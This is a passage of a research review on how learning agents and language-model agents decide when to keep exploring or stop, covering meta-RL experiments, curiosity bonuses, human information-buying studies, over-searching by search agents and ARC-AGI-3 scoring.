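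Rentschler and Roberts report some more direct evidence from the version of the bandit model trained without weight on later episodes. They ran it many times on the same task and measured the entropy of its choices across runs. The choices varied widely at first and became more uniform with experience, as one would expect from an agent that explores and then stops.

The fall in entropy is hard to interpret because each run began with the results of random actions already in the model's record. If those actions came from the task being tested, they gave the model information it would otherwise have had to explore to get. The random records also differed between runs, so even a model that never explored could choose different arms in different runs. Entropy would then fall as the runs converged on the same arm. The measured fall therefore combines a change in exploration with growing agreement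 between runs.

The researchers mapped where the model spent its time in the grid over ten runs on one map. It visited a wider range of squares early on and later concentrated on routes to the goal. But from the eighth episode onwards, it spent 73% of its steps on the starting square and the square next to it, although the shortest route takes only five moves. Runs that got stuck against a wall probably account for much of this, since each wasted step counts towards the total. Some runs never found the goal, so a narrower range of squares does not always mean the model has finished its search.

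Other researchers measure exploration by the places an agent visits instead of by reward. *METTA* (2026) measured what share of a maze an agent visited and how much its consecutive episodes overlapped. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) counted how many new positions a language model reached in a maze after failing. A comparison model trained on single episodes reached 4.11 new positions in its second episode if it had failed the first, and 1.27 in its third if it had failed the first two. The model trained across several episodes reached more. Counting new positions after a success would show more directly whether the search had stopped.

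### Exploration after the task changes

Lange and Sprekeler suspect that how long a changing environment stays roughly the same plays a similar role to lifetime. When an agent's knowledge goes out of date, further probing can become worthwhile even if the agent had good reason to stop, as the theory of changing environments predicts.

In *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025), Rentschler and Roberts trained a larger language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a grid game with hidden holes and a hidden goal. During testing, they replaced some of the model's choices with random actions for the first 20 episodes, fewer each time, and changed the map after 30 episodes without telling the model. Its average reward over 50 runs dropped sharply and then recovered almost to its previous level. By their schedule, the random actions had ended before the map changed, so the model had to recover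 through its own choices.

The recovery suggests that the model searched again, but the researchers did not measure how much. They also observed that it often repeated the same path until it ran out of steps, and that it settled on poor routes unless they forced some random actions at the start. The maps in its training data changed every 20 to 40 episodes, so it had already been trained on many such changes.

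An agent that is no longer rewarded on its usual route learns of the change without probing. But if the usual route still works and a better one has opened elsewhere, the agent can discover it only by probing. An agent could therefore pass every test in which its familiar option gets worse and still never check the alternatives while things are going well.

Many experiments with changing tasks cannot detect this failure. The networks in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) played a two-armed bandit in which the chance of a reward drifted quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. They gave more weight to recent rewards in the fast episodes, so they had learned to adjust to the rate of change. But the two arms' chances added up to 1, so a network could track both arms by pulling only one. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* has a similar limitation. Its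 networks chose between two options with payoff rates of 70% and 30%, which swapped once, without warning, near the middle of a block of trials. A run of failures on the preferred option was enough to show that the rates had swapped.

If an agent can predict a change, it may have nothing to explore. *Biologically plausible gated recurrent neural networks for working memory and learning-to-learn* trained networks on a bandit whose two arms swapped payouts after every 100 pulls. One example network chose the better arm 99.8% of the time, or one wrong pull in every five episodes. When the payouts were assigned at random for each episode, an example network made nearly three wrong pulls per episode. In the predictable version, the networks made fewer mistakes if they also received a signal when the payouts swapped.

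Bandits with independently drifting arms are a better test, because an agent can learn about an arm only by pulling it. Flimm, Tuzsus and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity*, trained 180 networks on four-armed bandits of this kind. During tests of 300 pulls, the networks switched arms on about 13% to 15% of pulls, depending on their size, so they did not settle permanently on one arm.

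An agent may switch arms to probe an uncertain one or to take the one it already believes is best. To separate the two, Flimm and colleagues fitted a model of choice that could include a preference for uncertain arms. Only the largest networks, with 576 hidden units, clearly showed this preference, and they switched less often than the smallest networks. The smaller networks kept switching, but there was no evidence that they were seeking information. The fitted model assumes that an agent's preferences stay constant throughout the test, so it cannot show whether probing faded and then returned after a large change.

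An earlier experiment, in *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022), measured the return of exploration more directly, although its agent's weights were not fixed. As the agent learned, a second learning process adjusted how strongly it favoured random actions. When the second process received information about recent rewards, it quickly increased this tendency after each change of task. Without that information, rewards took longer to recover. Exploration therefore restarted in response to a drop in reward, so it would not help the agent notice when rewards improved elsewhere.

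Recent work on transformers in changing environments has mostly studied what they can achieve in principle or how well they recover reward. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a suitable transformer can match the best possible rate of loss in a changing bandit, but this does not imply that ordinary training will produce one. *TIMRL* (2025) trains simulated animals whose required speed or direction can change at any step.

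Run and Ding (2026) observe in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that studies often omit recovery time, the number of steps after a change until an agent's average performance again reaches a set share of the best possible. They also describe "context inertia", in which a long record of earlier success outweighs new evidence and delays the agent's response. To test for it, they suggest varying the length of the agent's record from before a change while keeping the evidence after the change the same. If a longer record delays the response, the agent gives too much weight to old results.

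Whether a model starts exploring again after a change may depend on whether its training included changes. Flimm and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which networks trained on moderate or varied rates of change adapted better to new rates than networks trained only on slow change. Run and Ding suggest that a model trained on records of unchanging tasks may learn to keep relying on whatever worked before. Such a model could stop exploring at the right time in every training task and still fail to start again when its knowledge goes out of date.

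## Agents that stop too soon or keep looking

A trained agent can stop exploring too soon or continue too long, even in a task that never changes. Some agents settle for a modest reward because training removed their exploration before it could lead them to a larger one. Others keep exploring because their designers reward them for surprise, which may never run out.

### When training removes exploration

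Exploring helps an agent only if it can use what it finds, and it can learn to use information only if it has some. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, because a network at the start of training can neither explore effectively nor use what it finds.

Return to the earlier choice between a known arm that pays 0.5 and an unknown arm that pays either 1 or 0 on every pull, with a probability p = 0.2 of being the good kind. Suppose that the agent probes the unknown arm once, and on every later step picks the better arm with probability q. An agent that uses the result perfectly has q = 1, and one that ignores it and picks at random has q = 0.5. Compared with pulling the known arm on all N steps, the probe changes the expected total reward by

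p − 0.5 + 0.5(N − 1)(p + q − 1).

| Chance of picking the better arm after the probe (q) | Change in total reward, 100 steps | Change in total reward, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −15.2 | −150.2 |
| 0.7 | −5.3 | −50.3 |
| 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 49.7 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 99.6 |

A longer lifetime makes probing more worthwhile only if the agent uses the result well enough. If q is below 0.8, the extra steps give it more chances to pick the wrong arm, and the loss grows. Training then makes probing rarer, so the network has fewer results to learn better choices from, and it ends up pulling the known arm every time.

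Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, trained five RL² networks on a bandit with 100 pulls. The first arm always gave a reward of 0.5. The other arms averaged 0 across tasks, but the best of them usually gave much more than 0.5. Four of the five networks learned to pull only the first arm, for a total of 50. The average over all five was 56.1, so the fifth must have earned about 80. Thompson sampling, which needs no training, earned 123.3. When the researchers cut the first arm's reward to 0, RL² learned to explore and earned a high total, even though the change only reduced the reward available.

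Lange and Sprekeler also found networks that never explored, but in tasks where exploring was barely worthwhile. In Norman and Clune's bandit, exploring could more than double the reward.

VariBAD, which searched the five-by-five grid well, failed in a similar way on a harder grid. Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, built three connected rooms with three hidden goals. The first goal gave 1 point per step. Reaching it unlocked a second goal worth 10, and reaching that one unlocked a third worth 100. VariBAD learned to find the first goal and stay there for the rest of its 50 steps. The better goals were present throughout training, so unfamiliar tasks cannot explain the failure.

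The paper's own method, HyperX, adds two bonuses to the reward during training, one for reaching unfamiliar combinations of position and belief and one for visiting places where the network's predictions are still wrong. Agents trained this way learned to find all three goals.

Zintgraf and colleagues also tested whether poor beliefs were the cause. In another task, a simulated animal had to walk some distance before it could learn whether forward or backward movement earned reward. They gave one agent the exact posterior at every step, and it still averaged −3.0 points. With the bonus for unfamiliar combinations, it averaged 824. An agent can therefore track its uncertainty exactly and still fail to learn that exploring is worthwhile.

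The failure can occur even when exploring doesn't lower the agent's score. Liu and colleagues placed an agent in a 3D world where a sign behind a barrier gave the colour of the object to collect. The right object earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. The agent had a whole unscored episode to find and read the sign. Networks that learned exploration and exploitation together never learned to read it. They stayed away from all the objects and earned close to 0.

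Liu and colleagues' method, DREAM, trains exploration and exploitation separately. During training, the exploiting part receives a code that identifies the task, so it can learn to fetch the right object before the exploring part has found the sign. The exploring part earns reward for uncovering the information the exploiting part needs from that code, minus a small penalty for each step. It learned to read the sign. The penalty also favors stopping once it has uncovered everything useful, because further steps only lose reward.

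First-Explore, Norman and Clune's method, also trains two policies, one to explore and one to exploit. It earned 127.7 in the bandit where RL² averaged 56.1. But its explorer does not decide when to stop. After training, the researchers test different numbers of exploratory episodes and keep the number with the highest average total reward, so an agent that finds the best arm on its first pull still explores until the fixed switch. Norman and Clune suggest that a learned switch could replace the fixed one.

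They also warn that the explorer ignores penalties for its own actions. A kitchen robot might try dangerous actions while testing a recipe, even if its designers had penalised them. A method that keeps an agent from stopping exploration too early can therefore remove a good reason for it to hold back.

Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, still find the underlying problem in robots that learn to identify a task and control their bodies at the same time. They train task identification on a simplified body first, then reuse it on more complex ones. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) lets designers withhold reward from exploratory attempts, so that only later attempts drive learning. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* rewards new states with a bonus that fades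 within each trial, and lets the user choose at test time how strongly the agent favours exploring.

Rentschler and Roberts obtained exploration from reward alone, but they started from a language model that may already have been able to use a record of past results. If so, it would have avoided much of the difficulty of learning to explore and learning to use the results at the same time.

### Rewards for surprise

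A bonus that helps an agent explore can also prolong its exploration. Zintgraf and colleagues saw this temporarily in a task with a hidden treasure. The agent could search for the treasure on foot or, for an extra penalty, climb a mountain and see it from the top. Midway through training, the HyperX agent climbed the mountain and stayed there, because its predictions were poor at the top and it kept receiving a bonus for prediction errors. It later learned to look for the treasure and go straight to it.

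The bonus shrank in this case because the network could learn to predict its observations. Zintgraf and colleagues also gradually reduced the weight of both bonuses during training, so that the finished agent would not keep exploring to earn them.

But some prediction errors never shrink. The standard example is a noisy television. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put one in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. An agent that earns reward for prediction errors can keep changing the channel, because it never learns to predict the next picture. The agent learned to reach the goal more slowly with the television in the maze. Aslanides's agents that sought improbable observations stayed beside a source of noise for the same reason.

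An agent can keep making large prediction errors when it has little left to learn, as happens with a fair coin. Suppose the agent initially considers every possible bias of the coin equally likely and predicts each toss as a number between 0 (tails) and 1 (heads). If heads and tails have come up equally often, its best prediction is 0.5. The squared error is then 0.25 whichever way the coin lands, even after a million tosses.

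Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate expected information gain with a formula that, for the next toss, amounts to

expected information gain = H[next toss] − E(H[next toss, if the bias were known]).

H is entropy in bits, and E is the average over the agent's current beliefs about the bias. For a coin that looks fair, the first term is always 1 bit. The second term starts at 0.721 bits and approaches 1 as the agent becomes confident that the coin is fair. The difference between the two terms is what the agent can still learn, and it approaches zero.

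| Tosses seen, half of them heads | Squared prediction error | Expected information gain from the next toss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.279 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.0070 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.0007 |

Suppose the agent could leave the coin for another task that gives 0.05 points per step. An agent whose reward is its squared prediction error would never leave, because it keeps getting 0.25 points per toss. An agent that gets one point per bit of expected information gain would leave after about 12 tosses, if heads and tails stay even.

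### Bonuses that fade as beliefs settle

Caron and colleagues proved that a bonus for information gain fades to zero in a broad class of environments, including ones with random noise. The proof assumes that the agent's prior allows for the true rules of the environment and that its beliefs converge on those rules as data accumulates. Each policy's value then converges to what it would have been without the bonus, so the bonus doesn't distort the agent's choices in the long run.

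The long run can be very long. For one standard type of model, the guaranteed rate is

n^(−1/(2 + d/α)),

where n is the number of observations, d is the number of dimensions of the space the agent is learning about, and α measures how smooth the unknown rules are. With d = 2 and α = 2, halving this guarantee takes eight times as much data. With d = 20 it takes 4,096 times as much. An agent that chooses its observations well may learn faster, but the proof gives little assurance that it will stop soon in a rich environment. It also assumes fixed rules, so the bonus need not disappear if the rules keep drifting.

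Caron and colleagues then tested the idea in Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to leave a valley. They added random noise to the car's movement. As the agent's model of the environment improved, the expected information gain approached zero, while prediction error levelled off well above zero. Because the car followed a random policy, the result confirms that the signal fades, but not that an agent pursuing it would change its behaviour at the right time.

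In a second test, agents used their models to plan ahead for information as well as reward. When noise varied with speed and position, the agent with the information-gain bonus escaped the valley in 18 of 20 runs of 1,000 steps, while an otherwise identical agent with a bonus for unpredictable outcomes escaped in 8. When noise was the same everywhere, they escaped in 17 and 10 runs, respectively. Seeking out noise thus takes time away from useful exploration.

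Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, go further and make the agent's interest in reward depend on how much it knows. Most methods add a bonus to the estimated reward r. EUBRL mixes the two:

(1 − u) × r + u × e, where u = e/eₘₐₓ.

Here e is the part of the agent's uncertainty about an action's result that more data could remove, and eₘₐₓ is its highest possible value. An agent that knows nothing about an action therefore gives no weight to its unreliable reward estimate and full weight to learning. In the simplest version, e is 1/√n after n tries and eₘₐₓ is 1. After four tries, the mixture is half the estimated reward plus 0.25. After 100 tries, it is 90% of the estimated reward plus 0.01, whereas a bonus of 1/√n added in the usual way would still be 0.1.

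Ma and Lee proved that, for a broad class of priors, EUBRL's worst-case guarantees are close to the best any algorithm can have. These guarantees limit both the total reward it loses while learning and the number of steps on which its policy is clearly worse than the best one.

They also compared EUBRL with an agent that planned from its current beliefs without any bonus. The test environment had two loops of five steps each, one giving 2 points per lap and the other 1. The best total in 1,000 steps is therefore 400, and staying in the worse loop yields 200. EUBRL averaged 395. The agent without a bonus averaged 233, which suggests it usually settled in the worse loop.

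When exploration is tied to uncertainty, the stopping point depends on the agent's own estimate of its uncertainty. Ma and Lee constructed a two-armed bandit in which the agent begins with a confident but false belief about which arm is better. Because its estimated uncertainty is low, its exploration bonus is too small to make it try the other arm, and with high probability it keeps choosing the worse one indefinitely. A milder failure can occur when the agent estimates uncertainty from how much past rewards have varied. If those rewards have all been nearly the same, it may stop exploring too early.

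Fading bonuses also don't distinguish useful from useless information. Liu and colleagues tested this with an agent that could ride coloured buses to possible goals and grey buses to places that never helped. DREAM normally filters out information that the exploiting part doesn't need. Without this filter, the agent wasted its exploration on the grey buses and earned little reward. A bonus for information gain would disappear once the agent knew every route, but a Bayes-optimal agent would never ride a grey bus.

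### People who buy information

Human behaviour offers a test of whether learners shaped by a long outer process value information only for its uses. In one brain-imaging experiment, people saw lotteries with one possible gain and one possible loss, which were equally likely at first. They decided whether to accept each lottery. They could then buy a report on which outcome was really more likely, and change their decision after reading it.

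The standard formula gives the most that such a report is worth to someone who cares only about average winnings. Suppose a lottery is equally likely to gain $12 or lose $6. It is worth $3 on average, so this person accepts it. Now suppose a report will first show that one of the outcomes has a probability of 5/6. If the gain is more likely, the lottery is worth $9 on average and the person accepts it. If the loss is more likely, the lottery is worth −$3 on average and the person declines it, getting nothing. Each result is equally likely, so the person averages $4.50 with the report. That is $1.50 more than without it, so the report is worth $1.50.

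If the likelier outcome has a probability of only 2/3, the lottery is never worth less than $0, so accepting it is never a mistake and the report is worth nothing. The same is true at 5/6 if the possible loss is only $1.

The subjects' purchases largely followed decision value, which predicted them much better than a fixed bonus for any information did, and also better than a bonus proportional to the uncertainty the report would remove. But the subjects bought more information than decision value alone could justify, particularly when the lottery was attractive.

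Anticipation was the best explanation the researchers tested. People may enjoy looking forward to a likely gain or dread a likely loss, and a report changes what they expect. Adding anticipation improved the predictions, while adding either of the simple bonuses did not. The extra demand therefore depended on what the information was about as well as how much there was. An agent with a bonus for information gain would respond to the amount, regardless of what the information was about.

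The reports could also improve decisions, so this demand is inferred from a statistical model. The evidence is clearer when no decision is possible. In 2009 Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka found that monkeys preferred to learn the size of a reward in advance, although they could do nothing to change it. The dopamine neurons that signal expected reward also responded to the prospect of this information. Many people likewise want to know early whether they have won a raffle. Anticipation can also make people avoid information, as when someone would rather not hear the result of a cancer test.

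### Evolution as an outer loop

Evolution, like meta-RL, has two loops. Selection changes a species over many generations, and each animal learns within its lifetime. If selection favours only survival and reproduction, yet animals still want information they cannot use, then selecting for one kind of success can also produce a desire for something that only tended to accompany that success.

This might happen because working out the value of information requires deciding what to do for each possible answer, which is hard with an unfamiliar kind of information. A general liking for news about rewards is much simpler, and would have served an animal well if such news usually came in time to be useful. Norman and Clune similarly suggest that an artificial explorer trained on a sufficiently advanced sequence of tasks could develop an analogue of curiosity, though they have not tested this.

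The experiments with people and monkeys are consistent with this account but don't establish it, because they measure present preferences, not their origins. A taste for anticipation could be a side effect of how brains represent future rewards, or people could have learned it during their own lives. The experiments do support the modest claim that a learner produced by an outer loop can want information beyond its practical use. They don't support an unlimited appetite for information, since the subjects responded to prices and mostly bought information when it could improve their decisions.

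The analogy with trained networks is also weak in places. Evolution cannot score each action as it happens, so animals evolved internal rewards, such as pleasure and curiosity, that guide learning during life. In memory-based meta-RL, the training process scores the network's actions directly, and the network can learn when to search without any internal reward for information. It might still develop something that works like such a reward, but the method doesn't require it.

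The penalty for seeking useless information also differs between networks and animals. In the five-by-five grid, every step away from a known goal loses reward, and the network meets this penalty across a great many training tasks. An animal that looks at something irrelevant often loses very little, and what it sees may turn out to matter later in a changing world. There would then have been little selection against the habit. Networks are therefore more likely to develop a lasting tendency to seek information if their training tasks resemble the animal's situation, where information is easy to get and nearly always proves useful, than if they are trained on grids.

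Researchers could test this by training one group of networks on tasks where information almost always helps them earn reward, and another on tasks where much of it is useless and looking at it reduces their reward. They could then offer both groups information that cannot affect their choices, varying how much reward the networks must give up to see it. If the first group kept giving up reward even after it had time to learn that the information was useless, that would indicate a preference for information itself.

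## Whether language-model agents stop when they know enough

A language-model agent acts by writing commands, such as a search query or a move in a game, and reading the results. Its situation is often closer to the animal's than to that of the agent in the grid, because a search carries almost no penalty and usually helps. Language-model agents often keep searching after further searches stop helping. In bandit problems and long research tasks, however, they tend to stop too soon, which is evidence against a general drive to seek information.

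### Bandits and games

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 bandit problems written as text, with no special training for the task. In the main problem, one of five arms paid out with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. With the simplest prompt, which listed every earlier pull, GPT-4 stopped pulling the best arm and never returned to it in more than 60% of its 20 runs of 500 pulls. Other combinations of model and prompt failed in the opposite way, with the model pulling all the arms about equally often and never narrowing them down.

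GPT-4 succeeded only when the prompt hinted that it should explore, replaced the list of pulls with each arm's average payout, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. It failed without the averages. It therefore struggled partly because it had trouble working out what it had already learned, and an agent that cannot do this may stop exploring too early or too late.

These models are now obsolete, but small models still tend to stop exploring early. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that two models with 8 billion parameters explored too little, while the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 did about as well as the 32-billion-parameter version.

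*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured how many arms three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model tried in 50 pulls. With ten arms, the smallest model tried 40% of them on average and the two larger ones 65%. The models tried hardly any new arms after the first ten pulls, and mostly repeated the best one they had found. When the researchers made them try every arm once at the start, the largest model came close to the results of a standard exploration algorithm, which suggests that it could use the information well but did not gather enough of it on its own.

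Schmied and colleagues then fine-tuned the smallest model by reinforcement learning, with the payouts as its reward. The share of arms it tried fell at first, then rose to about half. Giving it an extra point during training each time it tried a new arm raised the share to 70%. Unlike a reward for surprise, this bonus runs out once the agent has tried every arm.

Trying more arms is not always better. With 20 arms, trying each one once would use 40% of the 50 pulls. The larger models tried fewer than half of the 20 arms and still lost less reward than the exploration algorithm. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short runs, but in short runs even an optimal agent may leave some arms untried.

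*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) uses a game in which players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. In 500 attempts, OpenAI's o1 found 177 elements on average, people found 42 and GPT-4o found 35. The game measures how well a model chooses what to try next, but it doesn't test stopping, because discovery is the only aim and hundreds of elements remain to be found.

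Training across repeated attempts can make a language model explore more usefully, as it did for the model that Rentschler and Roberts fine-tuned. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let the small model Qwen3-4B attempt the same task up to three times. After each failure, the model wrote a reflection to guide its next attempt, and training rewarded actions in earlier attempts for success in later ones. In the puzzle game MineSweeper, the model solved 44.1% of boards on its first attempt and 74.4% within three. The best version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning solved more on its first attempt, 52.0%, but only 55.1% within three. The new method apparently taught the model to give up some early success for information it could use later. But each task ended at the first success, so the experiment cannot show whether the model would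 have stopped exploring once it had a solution.

Agents can also stop too early on long research tasks. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tended to settle on the first explanation that looked defensible and write its report after one shallow pass. Asking it to draw on ideas from other fields did not prevent this. An external program had to send it back to work, in one case after it tried to finish with a result that was no better than the baseline after accounting for random variation.

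### Searches that change nothing

When agents answer factual questions, the more common problem is that they search too much. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,188 questions. Half of these had no proper answer because they were about the future, rested on a false premise or left out something essential. For example, one question was about the capital of Georgia but didn't specify the country or the US state.

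To count unnecessary searches, the researchers took each question a model had answered correctly and made the model answer it again after fewer searches. They counted the smallest number of searches that still produced a correct answer as the number needed. Six models averaged 0.62 searches per question but needed only 0.36, so they searched about 70% more than necessary.

This figure relies on hindsight. Suppose an agent is 80% sure of an answer and searches to check it. In eight cases out of ten, the answer is already right and the search counts as unnecessary, but checking may still be sensible because it could catch the other two. Even a Bayes-optimal agent would therefore make some unnecessary searches by this measure. The figure also leaves out questions that the models got wrong, where they may have wasted even more searches.

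Across nine models, access to search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On unanswerable questions, however, the models correctly declined to give a direct answer less often with search (47.7% of cases) than without it (54.7%).

Xie and colleagues also varied how many searches OpenAI's o4-mini could make. Its overall accuracy was 57.4% with no searches, 60.9% with up to three and 60.1% with up to 19. Raising the limit from three to 19 almost doubled the computing cost per correct response. The exact costs are doubtful, because they are several times higher than those in the paper's main results for the same model with up to ten searches. But the accuracy figures show no benefit from allowing 19 searches instead of three.

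The models may have kept searching on unanswerable questions because they saw few signs that no answer existed. Xie and colleagues had a language model sort the documents that the searches returned. When every document suggested that a question was unanswerable, the models declined to answer in 89% to 99% of cases, compared with 16% to 20% when every document seemed to support an answer. This comparison was not controlled, because the two groups contained different questions. Only 13% to 22% of the documents found for the unanswerable questions suggested that no answer existed, since people seldom write down that something is unknown. When the researchers added artificial documents suggesting this to the collection, the share of correct refusals rose by less than 4 percentage points, perhaps because the searches seldom found them.

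Changing the instructions helped more. Telling the models that they could decline, showing them examples, or having them first judge whether a question was answerable raised correct refusals from 50.2% to between 60% and 63%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two points. The models' failure to decline was therefore probably not simply an inability to recognise unanswerable questions.

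### What training teaches about free searches

The way developers train search agents could explain much of this behaviour. Suppose an agent in training gets 1 point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, with no penalty for searching. A search that raises the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 92% adds 0.02 points on average, so training encourages it.

If the agent already knows the answer, another search does not change its reward, so training gives it no reason to stop. A habit of searching learned on questions where it helps can then carry over to questions where it does not. If every training question has an answer, training also never rewards the agent for giving up.

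If each search deducts 0.05 points, the search that raises the chance of success from 90% to 92% loses 0.03 points on average and the pointless one loses 0.05, so training discourages both. Some searches can lower the agent's score even without this deduction, because irrelevant results can mislead the agent or use up a limited number of steps.

Xie and colleagues also suggest that rewarding only the final result makes models inefficient, but they did not test this by training the same model with and without a penalty for each search.

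Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, trained a language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on tasks built from mathematical problems with known solutions, such as deciding how much stock to order. They hid some of the numbers in each problem. The agent could look these up, but it had a limited number of turns, and lookups left fewer of them for decisions. Its reward depended only on how good the outcome was.

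In one pair of example runs, the agent had to choose among 14 options and lost points for inspecting them. The untrained model inspected all 14, lost 134 points and ended with −40.71. The trained model stopped after eight, lost 27 and ended with 66.29. Both chose the same option, worth 93.29 points before deductions, so the untrained model lost 107 more points without making a better choice.

In another pair, the untrained model acted too soon, after looking at four of eight items, while the trained model looked at all eight and earned the highest possible score. Training therefore did not simply make the model seek less information. But these are selected examples, so they do not show how often the trained model stopped at the right time.

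Across five types of problem, training raised the average score from 0.204 to 0.815, where 1 is the best possible outcome. Better information-gathering explains only a small part of this gain, because the untrained model still scored only 0.231 when Shen and colleagues revealed all the hidden numbers at the start. Its low score came mostly from poor planning over a series of decisions, rather than from missing information.

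*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) instead gives the agent estimated probabilities for the hidden facts, so that it can judge whether what it might learn justifies exploring further. The agent receives these estimates either in its instructions alone or also during reinforcement learning. This should help agents that misjudge how much they know, but not those that judge correctly and fail to act on that judgment.

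### Puzzles that penalise wasted actions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so an agent must discover how each game works and what counts as winning by acting in it. The games are played on coloured grids and have several levels each. Later levels combine rules that the player has met before (*Schema*, 2026), so a good player should explore early and rely increasingly on what it has learned.

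The scoring penalises wasted actions. If h is the number of actions that a good first-time human player needed for a level and a is the agent's number, the score for a completed level is

(h/a)²,

with a limit on the extra credit for beating the human. Suppose that the human needed 20 actions. An agent that also needs 20 scores 100%, one that adds five unnecessary actions scores 64%, and one that adds 20 scores 25%. The official test cuts the agent off at five times the typical human number, where the score would be only 4%.

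Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first makes up 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. Taking twice as many actions as the human on the first level lowers the game's score by 5 percentage points, while doing so on the last level lowers it by 25. Exploring at the start can therefore improve an agent's score if it saves actions later.

In March 2026 the best model scored 0.50% on the official test, although people could solve every game. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard set-up, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports a standard score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

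An agent would score about 70% if it completed every level with 19% more actions than the human, or if it matched the human on levels worth 70% of the score and failed the rest. An agent that took twice as many actions as the human on every level would score only 25%, so a model with Astra's score cannot have wasted many actions on most of the levels it solved.

The standard instructions published in April told the model only that it was playing a game and should win, not that extra actions were penalised. If the later tests used the same instructions, Astra was efficient without being told about the penalty, though it may have recognised the benchmark and known its rules.

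These scores are still only indirect evidence that a model stops exploring at the right time, because they combine the actions it takes to learn the rules with those it takes to carry out a plan. A model could explore too much and make up for it with unusually short solutions. The scores also count only moves in the game, not reasoning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) observes that this strongly favours analysis and planning over trial and error. A model that wastes few moves here might still make many unnecessary searches in settings that don't penalise them.

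### Failing to notice, failing to act and wanting more

An agent may search for too long because it has not detected that searching no longer helps. It may also detect this but fail to stop, or it may seek information for its own sake. Counting searches is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Schmied and colleagues found that their largest Gemma model often failed to act on what it had correctly worked out. They asked it to calculate which arm the standard exploration algorithm would choose, and then to choose that arm. It identified the right arm 87% of the time. When it did, it chose that arm in only 21% of cases, and in 58% it chose the best arm among those it had already tried. As a result, the model explored too little.

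Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, found a similar gap that led to too much searching. They asked seven agents questions that required two facts and gave them up to eight actions and a small collection of documents to search. In some tests the search tool failed by returning passages about unrelated subjects. It sometimes recovered after one to three failures, so giving up at once was not always right.

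After each result, the researchers asked a separate copy of the agent whether the result was useful. Where the researchers recorded these judgments, the copies called a failed tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they kept searching, usually until they ran out of actions.

Many could have done better by answering from memory. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one of them by itself. When the researchers made it answer, it was right on 114.

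The four open-weight models rarely stopped to answer even when no one had asked them to judge the results. After writing five such judgments in their own reasoning, three of them almost never answered, and the fourth did so on only 6% of questions. Not all the models estimated that further searching would help. At 595 points, Llama 3.1 8B's own estimates gave it a better chance if it answered at once, but it did so at only 32 of them.

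The original instructions did not mention the limit of eight actions or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search was not necessarily irrational. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried several changes. When the instructions stated the limit, the three smallest models answered more often, but mostly on their last permitted action. When the limit rose to 16, these models moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth and were no more accurate.

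These three agents were told that each search would lose them 0.05 points and a correct answer would earn 1 point, but they did not stop any earlier. An agent that sees five useless results and searches twice more before answering loses 0.10 points. Those two searches are worthwhile only if they raise its chance of answering correctly by more than 10 percentage points, and in these tests a tool that had failed five times in a row never recovered. The penalty did affect Claude Haiku 4.5, which responded by answering almost every question regardless of what its searches had returned.

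Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents were responding to the evidence by comparing cases at the same step. In the first group, every result so far had been useless, while in the second, the latest result was useless but an earlier one had helped. An agent that stops because useless results have accumulated should answer more often in the first group, while one that responds only to the deadline should answer equally often in both. Without help, none of the four open-weight models answered more often in the first group.

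Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose decision to stop depended partly on the evidence without help. In a similar comparison, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer when the tool had failed from the start than when the tool had failed only later. Even so, after five useless results it often continued until it ran out of actions. When the researchers made answering its only option after five useless results, its success rate with a failed tool rose from 40% to 51%.

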